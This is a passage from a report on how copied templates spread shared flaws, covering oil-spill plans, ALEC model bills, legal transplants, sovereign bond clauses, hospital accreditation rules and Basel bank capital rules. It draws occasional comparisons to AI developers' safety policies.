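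Joe Barton, the senior Republican on the full committee, defended the companies' expertise but not their plans. He said their only real contingency plan had been to hope that the blowout preventer worked. A blowout preventer is a stack of valves on the seabed meant to seal a well in an emergency, and BP's had failed.

### A company with real equipment

Ten days after the hearing, Markey introduced a bill that would require the companies to update their plans (Office of Ed Markey, 2010). The industry also set up a task force on spill response. Its members included Marine Spill Response Corporation (Joint Industry Oil Spill Preparedness & Response Task Force, 2010), the contractor on which all five plans had relied. The contractor had firsthand knowledge of what had gone wrong at sea, but it also had an interest in how the task force judged its performance.

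A more important change came on 21 July, when ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips announced that they would together set up a non-profit firm, the Marine Well Containment Company, to develop and run equipment for capturing oil from a blown-out well. By February 2011, the firm had a first version of this system, designed to handle up to 60,000 barrels a day in water up to 8,000 feet deep. The companies were again relying on one shared supplier, but this time they had paid for equipment that none of them had owned before.

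In recommendations reproduced in IADC's *Oil Spill Response and Containment*, the commission called for realistic assessments of what companies could do and for demonstrations in deep water that such equipment worked. In July 2012, the containment company took part in a government drill in the Gulf and lowered a capping device, which seals a well from above, to a simulated wellhead almost 7,000 feet down. A drill is easier than a real blowout, when oil and gas are rushing out of the well, but it could reveal a fault in the shared design before all the member companies had to depend on it.

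## Copied bills, transplanted laws and standard contract clauses

The walruses in the oil companies' plans were good evidence that people had copied a text without reading it closely. But five plans are a small sample, and nobody could test whether a company that wrote its own plan would have done better. Copying is easier to study in law, because legislatures publish thousands of dated texts and researchers can measure some of the results. Much of the research concerns model legislation, bills that an outside group writes for lawmakers in many places to introduce as their own.

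The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) is one of the best-known sources of such bills in the United States. Conservative activists founded it in 1973 to bring companies together with state legislators, and task forces of both draft the bills. At the time of Hertel-Fernandez's *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), ALEC had about 2,000 legislators as members, roughly a third of all state legislators. Each paid $50 a year, while member companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000.

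### How researchers detect a copied law

Researchers look for copied laws with methods designed to catch plagiarism. One common measure is cosine similarity, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the number of times that word i occurs in texts A and B, then:

similarity = Σ AᵢBᵢ ÷ (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²)

Suppose one bill contains "infant" three times, "hospital" once and "parent" twice, and another contains "infant" three times, "hospital" twice and "parent" once. Counting only those words, the score is 13 ÷ 14, or 0.93. A score of 1 means that two texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 means that they have no words in common. Word order doesn't affect the score, so "the state may sue the company" and "the company may sue the state" would score 1.

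In a 2019 investigation with the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, USA Today and the Arizona Republic used a method that does take account of word order. Their software looked for strings of words that a bill shared with a model bill. It then gave the bill up to 100 points, based on the length of the longest shared string and the number of shared strings of at least five and at least ten words. The newspapers counted only bills that scored 80 or more. They found 10,000 copied bills over eight years, 2,100 of which became law, according to Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022). The Center for Public Integrity estimates that another 10,000 bills fell below the cut-off, so the total depends heavily on the score chosen.

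*Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, an academic study by Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, covered a longer period but only one group's proposals. It compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group with state bills from 1995 to 2013. It estimated that legislators had derived 10,370 bills from the proposals and enacted 1,573 of those bills.

Both counts measure influence rather than error, since a bill can match a model bill word for word and still be a good law. In both, roughly four-fifths or more of the copied bills failed to pass. A copied bill needs a legislature's vote to become law, but a company can adopt a copied safety policy without outside approval.

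### Which legislatures copy most

In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) examined whether "professional" legislatures, which have long sessions, well-paid members and plenty of staff, copy less than part-time ones. They used cosine similarity to compare nearly 400 bills covering 12 policies that spread between the states from 1982 to 2014. For each state that adopted a policy, they took its highest similarity score, from 0 to 100, with any earlier adopter.

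Other things being equal, the researchers' model predicted that a law would score about 21 points lower in California, which had the most professional legislature, than in New Hampshire, which had the least professional. With a different index of professionalism, the gap was 14 points. The existence of a model bill raised the score by about nine points. Spending on staff looked like the most important difference between legislatures, but Hansen and colleagues called that result suggestive because it was not statistically significant in a version of the analysis with weaker assumptions.

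Two laws can get a high similarity score despite an important difference. Oklahoma's 2011 law on deadly force in self-defence scored 88 against Florida's 2005 law, even though Oklahoma had extended the legal protection to people who use deadly force at work. Some of the similarity measured also has nothing to do with copying. For example, any two laws about abandoned infants will use the word "infant".

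Hertel-Fernandez had earlier studied both individual legislators and states. He obtained an internal ALEC list of 231 laws that states had enacted from its model bills in 1995 and combined it with a survey of legislators from that year. His model predicted that a state would enact about 14 such laws if its legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy, and about two if they spent the largest. The median state enacted three.

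He then examined 1,236 legislators in ten states. Those with no committee leadership role, who had less access to expert staff, took about 17% of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7% for those with three or more roles. The difference was largest among the most conservative legislators, at 35% compared with 10%, and he detected no difference among the most liberal. A shortage of staff therefore seems to make legislators copy bills whose aims they already share.

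Legislators themselves gave the same explanation. Gene Whisnant of Oregon, who had two part-time staff, one of them his wife, called ALEC "a great resource". Patrick Hope, a Virginia Democrat, said some of his fellow progressives had introduced ALEC bills without understanding how they might affect workers, because "we don't know what we don't know".

Hertel-Fernandez had data for only one year, and a correlation cannot prove that more staff would have reduced the copying. The list came from ALEC, which might have exaggerated its success, although he matched nearly all its claims in the ten states to real laws. Most importantly for the question of blind spots, he studied who relied on the bills, not whether the bills contained mistakes.

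### Mistakes that came with the text

In November 2011, Rachel Burgin, a Republican in the Florida House, introduced a resolution asking the federal government to reduce corporate taxes. She had forgotten to remove ALEC's mission statement from the boilerplate text, as ThinkProgress reported in *Florida Republican Forgets To Remove ALEC Mission Statement From Boilerplate Anti-Tax Bill*. One clause began "it is the mission of the American Legislative Exchange Council", according to the Miami New Times. Burgin later noticed the mistake herself. Like the dead expert's telephone number in the oil plans, the mistake did no practical harm, but it shows that a legislator could introduce a text without reading it carefully.

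A more serious mistake occurred in Missouri, where legislators passed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute. Governor Jay Nixon vetoed it for that reason. Hansen and colleagues trace the wrong citation to an ALEC model bill, which makes this a proven case of an error spreading from a template. Any other state that enacted the same text unchanged would have had the same error.

Indiana had a different problem with its Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 2015. Its legislators borrowed one provision that treated corporations as people and another that allowed religious freedom as a defence in disputes between private parties. South Carolina and Texas had already enacted similar provisions separately. In combination, the two provisions let businesses legally discriminate against gay and transgender customers, and Indiana's legislature quickly amended the law. Checking each provision against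 its source would not have revealed the problem, because it came from combining them. An AI developer that took its thresholds from one rival and its safeguards from another could have a similar problem.

### Whether copied laws work as well

None of this shows that copied laws usually work worse, but Joshua Jansa and Robert Dorrell tested that on three policies that all or nearly all states had adopted: laws against bullying, bans on vaping by young people, and a model law to encourage organ donation. They measured how much of each state's text came from other states and compared this with health surveys and donor registrations. Jansa told Route Fifty that copying was associated with about a 12% reduction in success, but that a copied law was still better than no law.

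The study did not explain the difference. Jansa suggested that legislators who negotiate their own text consult the people affected, notice practical problems and win support from the officials who must carry out the law. Alternatively, states with few legislative staff may also have weaker agencies, which would make their laws less effective whoever wrote them. If copying itself was responsible, the loss was modest, and a state with no time to write its own law was right to copy one.

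States can also learn from each other by copying. The judge Louis Brandeis called the states "laboratories of democracy", and the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) explains that if one state's experiment succeeds, others can adopt it. That works only if legislators copy something that has been tried. Garrett and Jansa, writing for the London School of Economics (2015), described two issues on which legislators tended to base their laws on interest groups' models rather than on other states' experiments. The states then had similar laws without having compared alternatives.

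Abortion law is a more encouraging example. In *How states learn from the success or failure of other states' laws*, Hinkle (2016) studied six kinds of abortion regulation from 1973 to 2010. New laws generally took about 3% of their text from an earlier one. This rose to 7% if the Supreme Court had upheld the earlier law, and to 21% if the federal appeals court covering the new state had done so. This fits the finding that organisations copy what has worked mainly where outcomes are highly visible, since court rulings are public and easy to understand. But a ruling that a law is constitutional doesn't show that it achieves its aims.

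### Transplanted legal systems

Some countries have imported whole legal systems. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001), Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard asked whether the way a country received its law mattered more than which law it received. They divided 49 countries into those that had developed their formal law largely on their own and those that had imported it, mostly in the nineteenth century. They called an importing country "receptive" if it had adapted the law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles.

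Japan adapted the foreign law it borrowed. Its reformers first drafted codes based on French law, then switched mainly to a German model and left room for local custom. Australia's settlers brought English law, which they already understood. Colombia copied a Spanish commercial code of 1829 without adapting it or already understanding it. It dropped a rule that companies needed state approval when the rule was still common in Europe, then brought it back from a Chilean code after most other countries had relaxed it. The records contain no reason for either change.

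To measure how well the law worked, the researchers combined five ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 10, into one index:

legality = 0.381 × efficiency of the courts + 0.578 × rule of law + 0.503 × absence of corruption + 0.347 × safety from expropriation + 0.384 × safety from broken contracts

The weights come from a standard statistical method that keeps as much of the variation between countries as possible in a single number. The average country scored about 16.

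| How the country got its law | Countries | Shareholder rights on paper (average score) | Legality, other things equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed it largely at home | 10 | 3.00 | Baseline |
| Imported it, and adapted it or already knew it | 11 | 3.27 | No clear difference |
| Imported it without either advantage | 28 | 2.89 | About 3 points lower |

Three points is about 70% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely countries differ. Shareholder protections on paper were nearly the same in all three groups, so comparing the texts of the laws would have missed most of the difference. This is stronger evidence on the report's question than any similarity score because it concerns whether copied rules worked. It also suggests that adapting differs from copying, since countries that adapted foreign law did about as well as those that wrote their own.

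The evidence has serious limits. The researchers used their own judgment to decide which countries had adapted the law or already knew it, and they recorded each answer only as yes or no. The result held when they reclassified several doubtful countries and when they used a different index of legality. But the groups differed in many other ways. Eighteen of the 21 countries in the first two groups belonged to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, compared with four of the 28 in the third. The researchers adjusted for membership, but with so little overlap, the adjustment may not have been enough.

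The familiarity test also partly separates colonies that Europeans settled from those they conquered, and conquest could have damaged institutions regardless of the law. Singapore and Hong Kong both count as unreceptive, yet they became rich financial centres under English commercial law. The legal scholar Bakardjieva Engelbrekt raises further difficulties, such as how to assign a country to a legal family and whether to count a transplant as a single event when courts keep changing the law afterwards.

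### The clause that lawyers kept copying

Sovereign bonds, the contracts under which countries borrow from investors, show how one flaw can persist. Many of them contain a *pari passu* clause, from the Latin for "on an equal footing". The borrower promises in this clause to maintain the equal ranking of the debt, according to *Restructuring sovereign debt after NML v Argentina* (2017). Lawyers had copied the clause from deal to deal for so long that its purpose was unclear. *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*, by Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati, examines the stories lawyers told about its origin.

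The clause has at least two possible meanings, and the difference matters little unless a country cannot pay everyone. It might only forbid the country from giving other debts a higher legal rank. Or it might require "ratable" payment, so that whenever the country pays some bondholders, it must pay the others in proportion.

Argentina defaulted in 2001 and later persuaded most bondholders to swap their bonds for new ones worth less. Some investors refused and sued for full payment. In January 2004, an association of New York banks supported a motion to stop such creditors from interfering with payments to others, according to *Boilerplate and Contract Interpretation* (2017). From 2011, New York courts nevertheless adopted the ratable reading and barred Argentina from paying holders of the new bonds unless it also paid those who had refused the swap. Argentina would not accept those terms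 and defaulted again in 2014. When it settled in April 2016, the hedge fund Elliott Management received about $2.4 billion, according to *Sovereign Debt Restructurings* (2017).

It is debatable whether the courts or the lawyers were at fault. Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*, think the courts arguably misread the clause. But lawyers had left it vague enough to misread, and meaningful revisions did not begin to appear until late 2014. In the meantime, borrowers issued trillions of dollars of bonds with the uncorrected wording. Neither borrowers nor lenders had wanted the outcome, according to a summary of Gulati and Scott's *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2012), a book for which they interviewed more than 200 people.

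By 2011 everyone in the market could read the rulings, so the flaw was no longer a blind spot. Lawyers still copied the old clause for about three years, which shows that a shared flaw can persist after people discover it.

### Why no firm went first

A law firm that improved the clause would have done the work and taken the risk, while its competitors could have just copied the result. Its client would also have had to explain to investors why its bonds differed from everyone else's. A term can be valuable because everyone uses it, even if another would be better. Gulati's *Innovation in Boilerplate Contracts* found evidence of this in bonds issued between 1995 and early 2004, where borrowers sometimes kept standard terms that they did not necessarily prefer.

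Suppose 50 countries use the same vague clause. Rewording it would save each of them $100,000 in expected losses, but the first to do so would pay an extra $500,000 in legal fees and interest because investors would be suspicious. No country would go first, even though a change by all 50 would save them $5 million. If they all changed together, nobody's bonds would look odd and most of the extra cost would disappear. (The figures are invented.)

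Changing the words could also create a new legal problem. Courts usually presume that sophisticated parties choose their words deliberately, as Choi, Gulati and Scott explain in *Variation in Boilerplate* (2017). If a country's new bonds expressly ruled out ratable payment, a creditor might argue that its old bonds must have allowed it. Careless variation is risky for the same reason. *Black Hole Apparitions*, Bernstein's 2017 reply to Choi and colleagues, summarises their account of how a clause loses its meaning: lawyers repeat it by rote and make nearly random changes to its wording, and no court or industry body confirms what it means. So variety among texts isn't always useful experimentation; here, nobody had designed the differences to find out which wording worked best.

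A whole market usually changes a standard clause after a signal that others will change it too. In *Revising Boilerplate*, Choi, Scott and Gulati (2019) found that industry-wide events that gave lawyers such a signal were key to widespread revision, and that large law firms appeared to speed it up. Until then, a party can use a flawed clause as leverage in a later dispute, as Scott, Choi and Gulati (2024) describe in *Contractual Landmines*. Parties have more reason to look for a flaw when more contracts contain it.

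### The case for uniform law

Uniform law tries to provide a common text and, unlike the bond market, someone responsible for it. American states have adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of rules for sales and other business dealings that a central group of drafters maintains and revises. A company that sells goods in 30 states can learn one set of rules instead of 30. A small legislature also gets a text that specialists have worked on for longer than its own staff could.

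The second benefit is shared interpretation. If two states have the same wording, a court in one can use the other's rulings, and businesses can predict the result before anyone sues. Hinkle's legislators had a similar reason for borrowing text that their own appeals court had upheld. However, a bad interpretation can spread too. The New York rulings were so alarming because many countries' bonds had much the same clause.

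The third benefit, repair, may matter most for shared blind spots. When drafters find a fault in a uniform text, they can write one correction and offer it to every state, which also gives the signal that bond lawyers lacked. Each legislature must still enact the correction, so it may not take effect everywhere at once, but no state has to work it out alone or explain why its law looks unusual.

So who maintains the text matters as much as how many people use it. Drahozal (2024), in *Third-Party Boilerplate Providers and Contractual Black Holes*, distinguishes the private law firms that drafted the bond clauses from trade associations and sellers of standard forms, which are more likely to be non-profit and to supply an industry standard. A trade association can issue a new edition of its form, while a law firm can change only its own next deal. Central drafters also make mistakes, as ALEC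 did with its wrong citation in Missouri.

Drafters can standardize a shared core and offer a choice of terms for the rest, so that users can still try different approaches where nobody knows the best one. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose much of the same central duty on AI developers, but each legislature would have to correct a shared flaw in its own law.

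## Hospital accreditation and copied clinical rules

Nobody was in charge of the clause that bond lawyers kept copying. American hospitals also follow common rules, but the Joint Commission, a private body, maintains many of them. It inspects hospitals against one set of standards and accredits those that pass. When the rules change, researchers can count what happens to patients.

US hospitals have a strong financial reason to pass inspection, because Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, pays only hospitals that are accredited by an approved organisation or reviewed by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) reports that about three-quarters of hospitals pay for accreditation and that the Joint Commission has more than 80% of that market. Its inspectors arrive unannounced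 every 18 to 36 months. They look mainly at staffing, policies and procedures, and less at whether patients recover. Medicare's requirement is coercive pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, although a hospital can choose its inspector.

Since 2002, accredited hospitals have also had to report how often they give certain recommended treatments, and in 2004 Medicare began to penalise hospitals that did not send it the same figures. Hospitals then became much more alike. Chassin, Loeb and colleagues (2010) report in *Accountability Measures* that the share of hospitals giving beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, to more than 90% of eligible patients discharged after a heart attack rose from 49.1% in 2002 to 96.8% in 2009. They believe that such improvements saved thousands of lives, but admit that nobody can know how much of the improvement would have happened anyway, because virtually every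 hospital took part, leaving no group for comparison.

### Early and late adopters of quality management

Hospitals also copy each other when no inspector requires it. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity*, used surveys and archival records from more than 2,700 US hospitals to study how they adopted total quality management, an approach to reducing errors and improving performance. Early adopters tailored the practices to their own hospitals to gain efficiency, while later adopters took the standard form and gained legitimacy.

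The researchers also predicted that having many partners already using the method would lead early adopters to tailor it more and late adopters to conform more. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Customization or conformity*, the results strongly supported their theory. Perhaps early adopters looked to their partners to learn what worked, while late adopters looked to them to learn what was normal.

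This is good evidence that the pressure to copy other hospitals grows as a practice spreads. It is weaker evidence that late adopters would have done better by tailoring the practice, because early adopters may have been better managed or had more to gain.

### The four-hour rule for pneumonia

The treatments hospitals had to report on included antibiotics for pneumonia, a lung infection. American guidelines had recommended a first dose within eight hours of arrival, but some researchers thought sooner would be better. *Timing of antibiotic administration and outcomes for Medicare patients* (Houck, Bratzler and colleagues, 2004) examined how the timing of the first dose was related to deaths, readmissions and length of stay in a national random sample of 18,209 pneumonia patients over 65 from 1998 and 1999. Medicare's own agency ran the study, according to Relias Media's *Antibiotic Timing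 for CAP*. The Infectious Diseases Society of America, which writes treatment guidelines, recommended a four-hour limit in 2003. The Joint Commission and Medicare scored hospitals by the same limit.

Chassin and colleagues accept that some evidence supported treating patients within the first several hours, but the evidence was inconsistent. American Family Physician (2006) pointed out that studies of Medicare patients had also found higher mortality among those who received antibiotics within two hours. This may only mean that doctors treated the sickest patients first, but if so, differences between patients treated early and late could also make early treatment look more beneficial than it was.

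A bigger problem was that everyone in the sample had pneumonia. A doctor in an emergency department may need several hours to find out whether a breathless, coughing patient has pneumonia, asthma or heart failure. Wachter et al. later listed, as their first lesson from the rule, that results from patients with a known diagnosis apply poorly, if at all, to patients without one.

The scoring made this worse. A hospital's score was the percentage of patients discharged with a diagnosis of pneumonia who had received antibiotics within four hours. A hospital lowered its score by treating pneumonia late, but not by giving needless antibiotics to someone with asthma. It could have scored 100% by giving antibiotics to every patient who arrived with a cough.

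*Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) looked for this effect at one hospital. It compared everyone admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia in the first half of 2003, before the guideline, with those admitted with it in the first half of 2005.

| At one hospital | January–June 2003 | January–June 2005 |
|---|---|---|
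| Patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis | 199 | 319 |
| Received antibiotics within four hours | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| Had a chest X-ray without abnormalities | 20.6% | 28.5% |
| Still had a pneumonia diagnosis at the end | 75.9% | 58.9% |

By these figures, the number of patients whose diagnosis was not confirmed rose from about 48 to about 131. Antibiotic use per patient rose by about a fifth. Mortality did not differ significantly, though 518 patients are too few to detect a small change.

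A study of another hospital found much the same. O'Reilly (2008) reported that the hospital's doctors were 39% more likely to misdiagnose pneumonia under the new rule. That study was also small, with 255 patients from before the change and 293 from after it, according to NEJM Clinician.

National evidence suggests otherwise. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) analyzed 13,042 emergency department visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of visits before public reporting began and in 11% afterwards, and antibiotic use went from 34% to 35%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that their results did not support relaxing the rule.

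If diagnoses everywhere had risen by 60%, as they did at Kanwar's hospital, the national figure should have reached about 16%, so that hospital was probably not typical. But the national survey did not record whether a diagnosis was correct and could not identify which hospitals stood to gain money from a better score. In a separate pilot that paid hospitals for performance, those with higher timing scores also gave more antibiotics to patients with conditions such as asthma and heart failure. The rule probably caused harm at some hospitals, but there is little evidence that it did at most.

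### How the rule changed

By 2008, the Joint Commission and the National Quality Forum, which endorses quality measures, had extended the limit to six hours and allowed hospitals to exclude cases with an uncertain diagnosis. The Infectious Diseases Society dropped the time limit and recommended only that patients receive their first dose in the emergency department.

Chassin and colleagues still weren't satisfied in 2010. They wrote that the original rule "undoubtedly" led doctors to give antibiotics to patients who did not have pneumonia, and that the six-hour version had the same basic flaw. They proposed that accreditors and payers use a measure only if:

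- strong evidence links the treatment to better outcomes;
- the measure accurately captures whether patients received the treatment;
- few other steps have to go right before the patient benefits;
- the measure has little or no chance of causing harm.

Of 28 measures that the Joint Commission shared with Medicare, they thought 22 met the criteria. The six-hour antibiotic rule failed because it could cause harm. Another measure, on discharge instructions for heart-failure patients, failed because it recorded only whether someone had ticked a box. Hospitals could score well with a cleverly designed form, and researchers had found no relationship between those scores and readmissions. The Joint Commission was already building the criteria into its programmes, so the antibiotic rule no longer had a place in accreditation.

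Central control spread the error quickly, because more than 98% of acute-care hospitals reported their scores, but it also sped up the correction. Kanwar's study came out in June 2007, and the revision followed within about a year. Bond lawyers took much longer to correct their clause.

Finding the error took longer than fixing it. Because nearly every hospital had the same limit, researchers could not compare hospitals using a four-hour limit with hospitals using an eight-hour limit in the same year. Those who suspected a problem had to compare a hospital with itself in earlier years. If the Joint Commission had introduced the rule in half the hospitals first, it might have had a clear answer within a year or two. Wachter et al. recommended that reporting programmes include a way to reassess their measures over time. Two years later, Chassin and colleagues described a formal process for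 doing so as "largely absent".

### The pain standards and opioid prescribing

The Joint Commission's pain standards drew heavier criticism. The commission introduced them in 2001 in response to widespread concern that hospitals left pain untreated. According to *It's all in the timing*, it developed them with help from the Wisconsin Cancer Pain Initiative, whose director called unrelieved pain "soul-destroying". One of the original standards was "Pain is assessed in all patients."

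In April 2016, Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing, a group that included state health officials, doctors and consumer advocates, asked the Joint Commission to re-examine the standards. The group was concerned that the standards were contributing to the epidemic of prescription opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction. Five days later, the Joint Commission replied that critics had misunderstood its requirements (American Hospital Association, 2016).

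David Baker, the Joint Commission's executive responsible for quality evaluation, replied in *The Joint Commission Pain Standards* that hospitals did not have to treat pain with drugs, let alone opioids, or keep treating a patient until the pain score reached zero. In 2009, the Joint Commission had dropped the rule that hospitals assess all patients for pain, except in behavioural health care. Baker also argued that opioid prescriptions had been rising for ten years before the standards and did not rise faster afterwards. Prescriptions rose from 76 million in 1991 to 97 million in 1997, according to the ACS Bulletin (2019).

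These figures show that the 2001 standards did not start the rise in prescribing, which was already under way in 1991. The standards may still have had an effect, because prescribing might have levelled off without them. Baker's data also covered only prescriptions filled at retail pharmacies, not drugs taken in hospital, where the standards applied most directly. A better test would have compared prescribing at accredited and state-surveyed hospitals before and after 2001.

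Baker's account suggests how the standards could have influenced hospitals beyond what they required. The Joint Commission had given examples of hospitals that treated pain as a "fifth vital sign", to be checked as routinely as a pulse. It never required this, and by 2002 it was describing the practice's unintended consequences. Baker also acknowledged that some organisations might still be assessing every patient for pain, years after the rule was removed. One reader of his article argued that hospitals fear the Joint Commission and so do more than its guidelines ask. The reader had no data, but a hospital that could lose its accreditation has reason to treat an example as a rule.

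The Joint Commission later revised the standards, partly in response to new federal prescribing guidelines. Hospitals must now identify and monitor patients at high risk of harm from opioids, and the Joint Commission encourages non-opioid and non-drug treatments.

### Whether accredited hospitals have better results

Lam and colleagues tested whether accreditation as a whole makes a difference. They examined about 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014, at 3,337 accredited hospitals and 1,063 that state agencies had surveyed instead.

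| Within 30 days | Accredited | State-surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, 15 medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, six types of surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. Patients rated their experience at 3.2 stars out of five at accredited hospitals and 3.4 at unaccredited ones. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission had about the same death and readmission rates as those accredited by a rival. On this evidence, patients would lose little if more hospitals switched to a rival, and researchers would have more variety to study.

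The two groups are hard to compare because they are so different. Of the state-surveyed hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital. Lam and colleagues adjusted for size, teaching status, location and patients' other illnesses, but their billing records did not show how sick each patient was on arrival. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that large hospitals treat the sickest patients, which would make accredited hospitals look worse than they are. Lam and colleagues were more concerned about the opposite bias, since richer hospitals are more likely to seek accreditation and may get better results because they have more money. An observational study cannot rule out either bias.

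Pellegrini also calculated that the differences for medical patients amounted to 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions at Joint Commission hospitals. The arithmetic is right for about three million patients, but the calculation assumes that accreditation caused the differences. The claim that 12,000 lives were saved is also hard to reconcile with the argument that the groups are too different to compare.

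Even a perfect version of this study would only partly answer the question about shared errors. State agencies also inspect hospitals, so the study compares two kinds of inspection and has no uninspected group. It also measures average results, and hospitals could share an error that barely affects the average death rate. At Kanwar's hospital, misdiagnosis rose without a significant change in mortality.

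Other research on accreditation is more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit, five found no effect and none found overall harm. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, so that count probably overstates the benefit somewhat. Lam and colleagues also cite a study of unannounced Joint Commission visits, which found that mortality fell among patients admitted during the week of a visit and then returned to its usual level. Staff could evidently do better while inspectors were watching, and audits of AI developers may also bring only temporary improvements.

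### The surgical checklist

The surgical safety checklist initially seemed to show that copying one procedure could save lives almost anywhere. The World Health Organization (WHO) developed the 19-item list to improve communication in surgical teams and make care more consistent. Between October 2007 and September 2008, researchers tested it at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. They recorded results for 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the list and 3,955 afterwards. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

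These hospitals differed greatly in wealth and in the patients they treated, which made it more plausible that the same list would work elsewhere. WHO estimated that using it worldwide could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Britain's National Health Service started a nationwide programme within weeks of the study's publication. Almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide eventually used the list or expressed interest in it.

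A much larger test came from Ontario, which from July 2010 required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, using data on more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

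The results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklist may still have reduced deaths. If the fall in deaths was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 later procedures. But the results rule out an effect as large as the one at the original eight hospitals, where the death rate fell by almost half.

### Why Ontario's results were so different

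Supporters of the checklist blamed Ontario's hospitals. Jason Leitch of Scotland's National Health Service told Global News that the checklist "hasn't been implemented properly". Scotland had reduced surgery-related deaths by 23% over six years with a set of measures that included checklists. Ontario's hospitals reported using the list in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but these figures were self-reported, and a commentator in MDedge's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* thought such figures unlikely. At one Dutch hospital, staff fully completed the list in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death there fell by 77%, but only for patients with a complete list. Urbach and colleagues suspect that much of this gap came from differences between the patients, which could happen if staff skip items in an emergency.

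Urbach thought the early claims might have been exaggerated. Staff at the eight hospitals knew researchers were studying them, and people often work more carefully when someone is watching. The original study also had no control group, so other improvements at the same hospitals could have contributed. By 2014, no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked.

Ontario's low death rate doesn't seem to explain the result. Most of its operations were low-risk day cases, but the change in deaths was also not significant among patients who stayed in hospital. Of these patients, 1.71% died before the checklist, slightly more than at the original eight hospitals, and 1.58% died afterwards.

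It is also hard to blame the use of a common template. Of the 92 Ontario hospitals that shared their checklists with the researchers, 79 used a version from the Canadian Patient Safety Institute, four used the WHO's and nine had customised their own. Results did not vary substantially by type of checklist, although nine hospitals are too few to show much about customisation. Early adopters did no better than late ones, whereas in Westphal's study of quality management they did.

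Training is a more promising explanation. Apart from the original trial, the studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much broader set of checklists. Ontario did not require formal team training, though 97 of its 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme or other special effort. A hospital can copy a checklist faster than it can get nurses to interrupt surgeons. Ontario's public figures recorded only whether a hospital had completed the list, not whether teams had discussed every item or ticked the boxes in silence.

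## Common capital rules for banks

Trouble at one bank can spread to the rest within days because banks lend to one another and own many of the same assets, whereas a hospital that follows a bad rule harms only its own patients. Large banks in most countries also follow the Basel Accords, a common set of rules on how much of their lending they must fund with their own money. Some critics argue that these rules made banks so alike that a single mistake helped cause the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

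### What a bank saved by holding securities

A bank runs mostly on borrowed money, including its customers' deposits. Its capital is the part it does not owe to anyone, mainly shareholders' money, and losses come out of that first. Under the first Basel Accord, agreed in 1988, a bank needed capital equal to at least 8% of its assets, after adjusting each asset by a "risk weight":

capital required = 8% × risk weight × value of the asset

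Ordinary business loans had a weight of 100% and home mortgages 50%. Mortgage-backed securities give investors a share of the payments on a large pool of mortgages. Issuers divide the pool into slices called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses and the top one the last, so rating agencies usually gave the top tranche their best grade, AAA. In November 2001, American regulators adopted the Recourse Rule, which based the weight of a tranche on its credit rating. The second Basel Accord, in 2004, used nearly the same weights.

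| Asset | Risk weight | Capital needed for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Business loan | 100% | $80 |
| Home mortgage | 50% | $40 |
| Mortgage security rated AAA or AA | 20% | $16 |
| US Treasury note | 0% | $0 |
| Bottom tranche of a mortgage pool | 1,250% | $1,000 |

A bank that replaced $1 billion of mortgages with highly rated securities therefore cut its required capital from $40 million to $16 million. Or it could keep the same capital and hold more assets. Romano (2019) points out in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* that the $40 supporting one $1,000 mortgage would support $2,500 of securities. If both investments earned one percentage point more than the bank's borrowing cost, the bank would make $25 on the securities instead of $10 on the mortgage. But a 1.6% fall in the securities' value would wipe out the capital behind them, compared with a 4% fall for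 the mortgage.

The rules favoured these securities even over other assets with the same grade. Banks had to hold five times as much capital against an AAA corporate bond as against an AAA tranche, although the tranche usually paid more interest.

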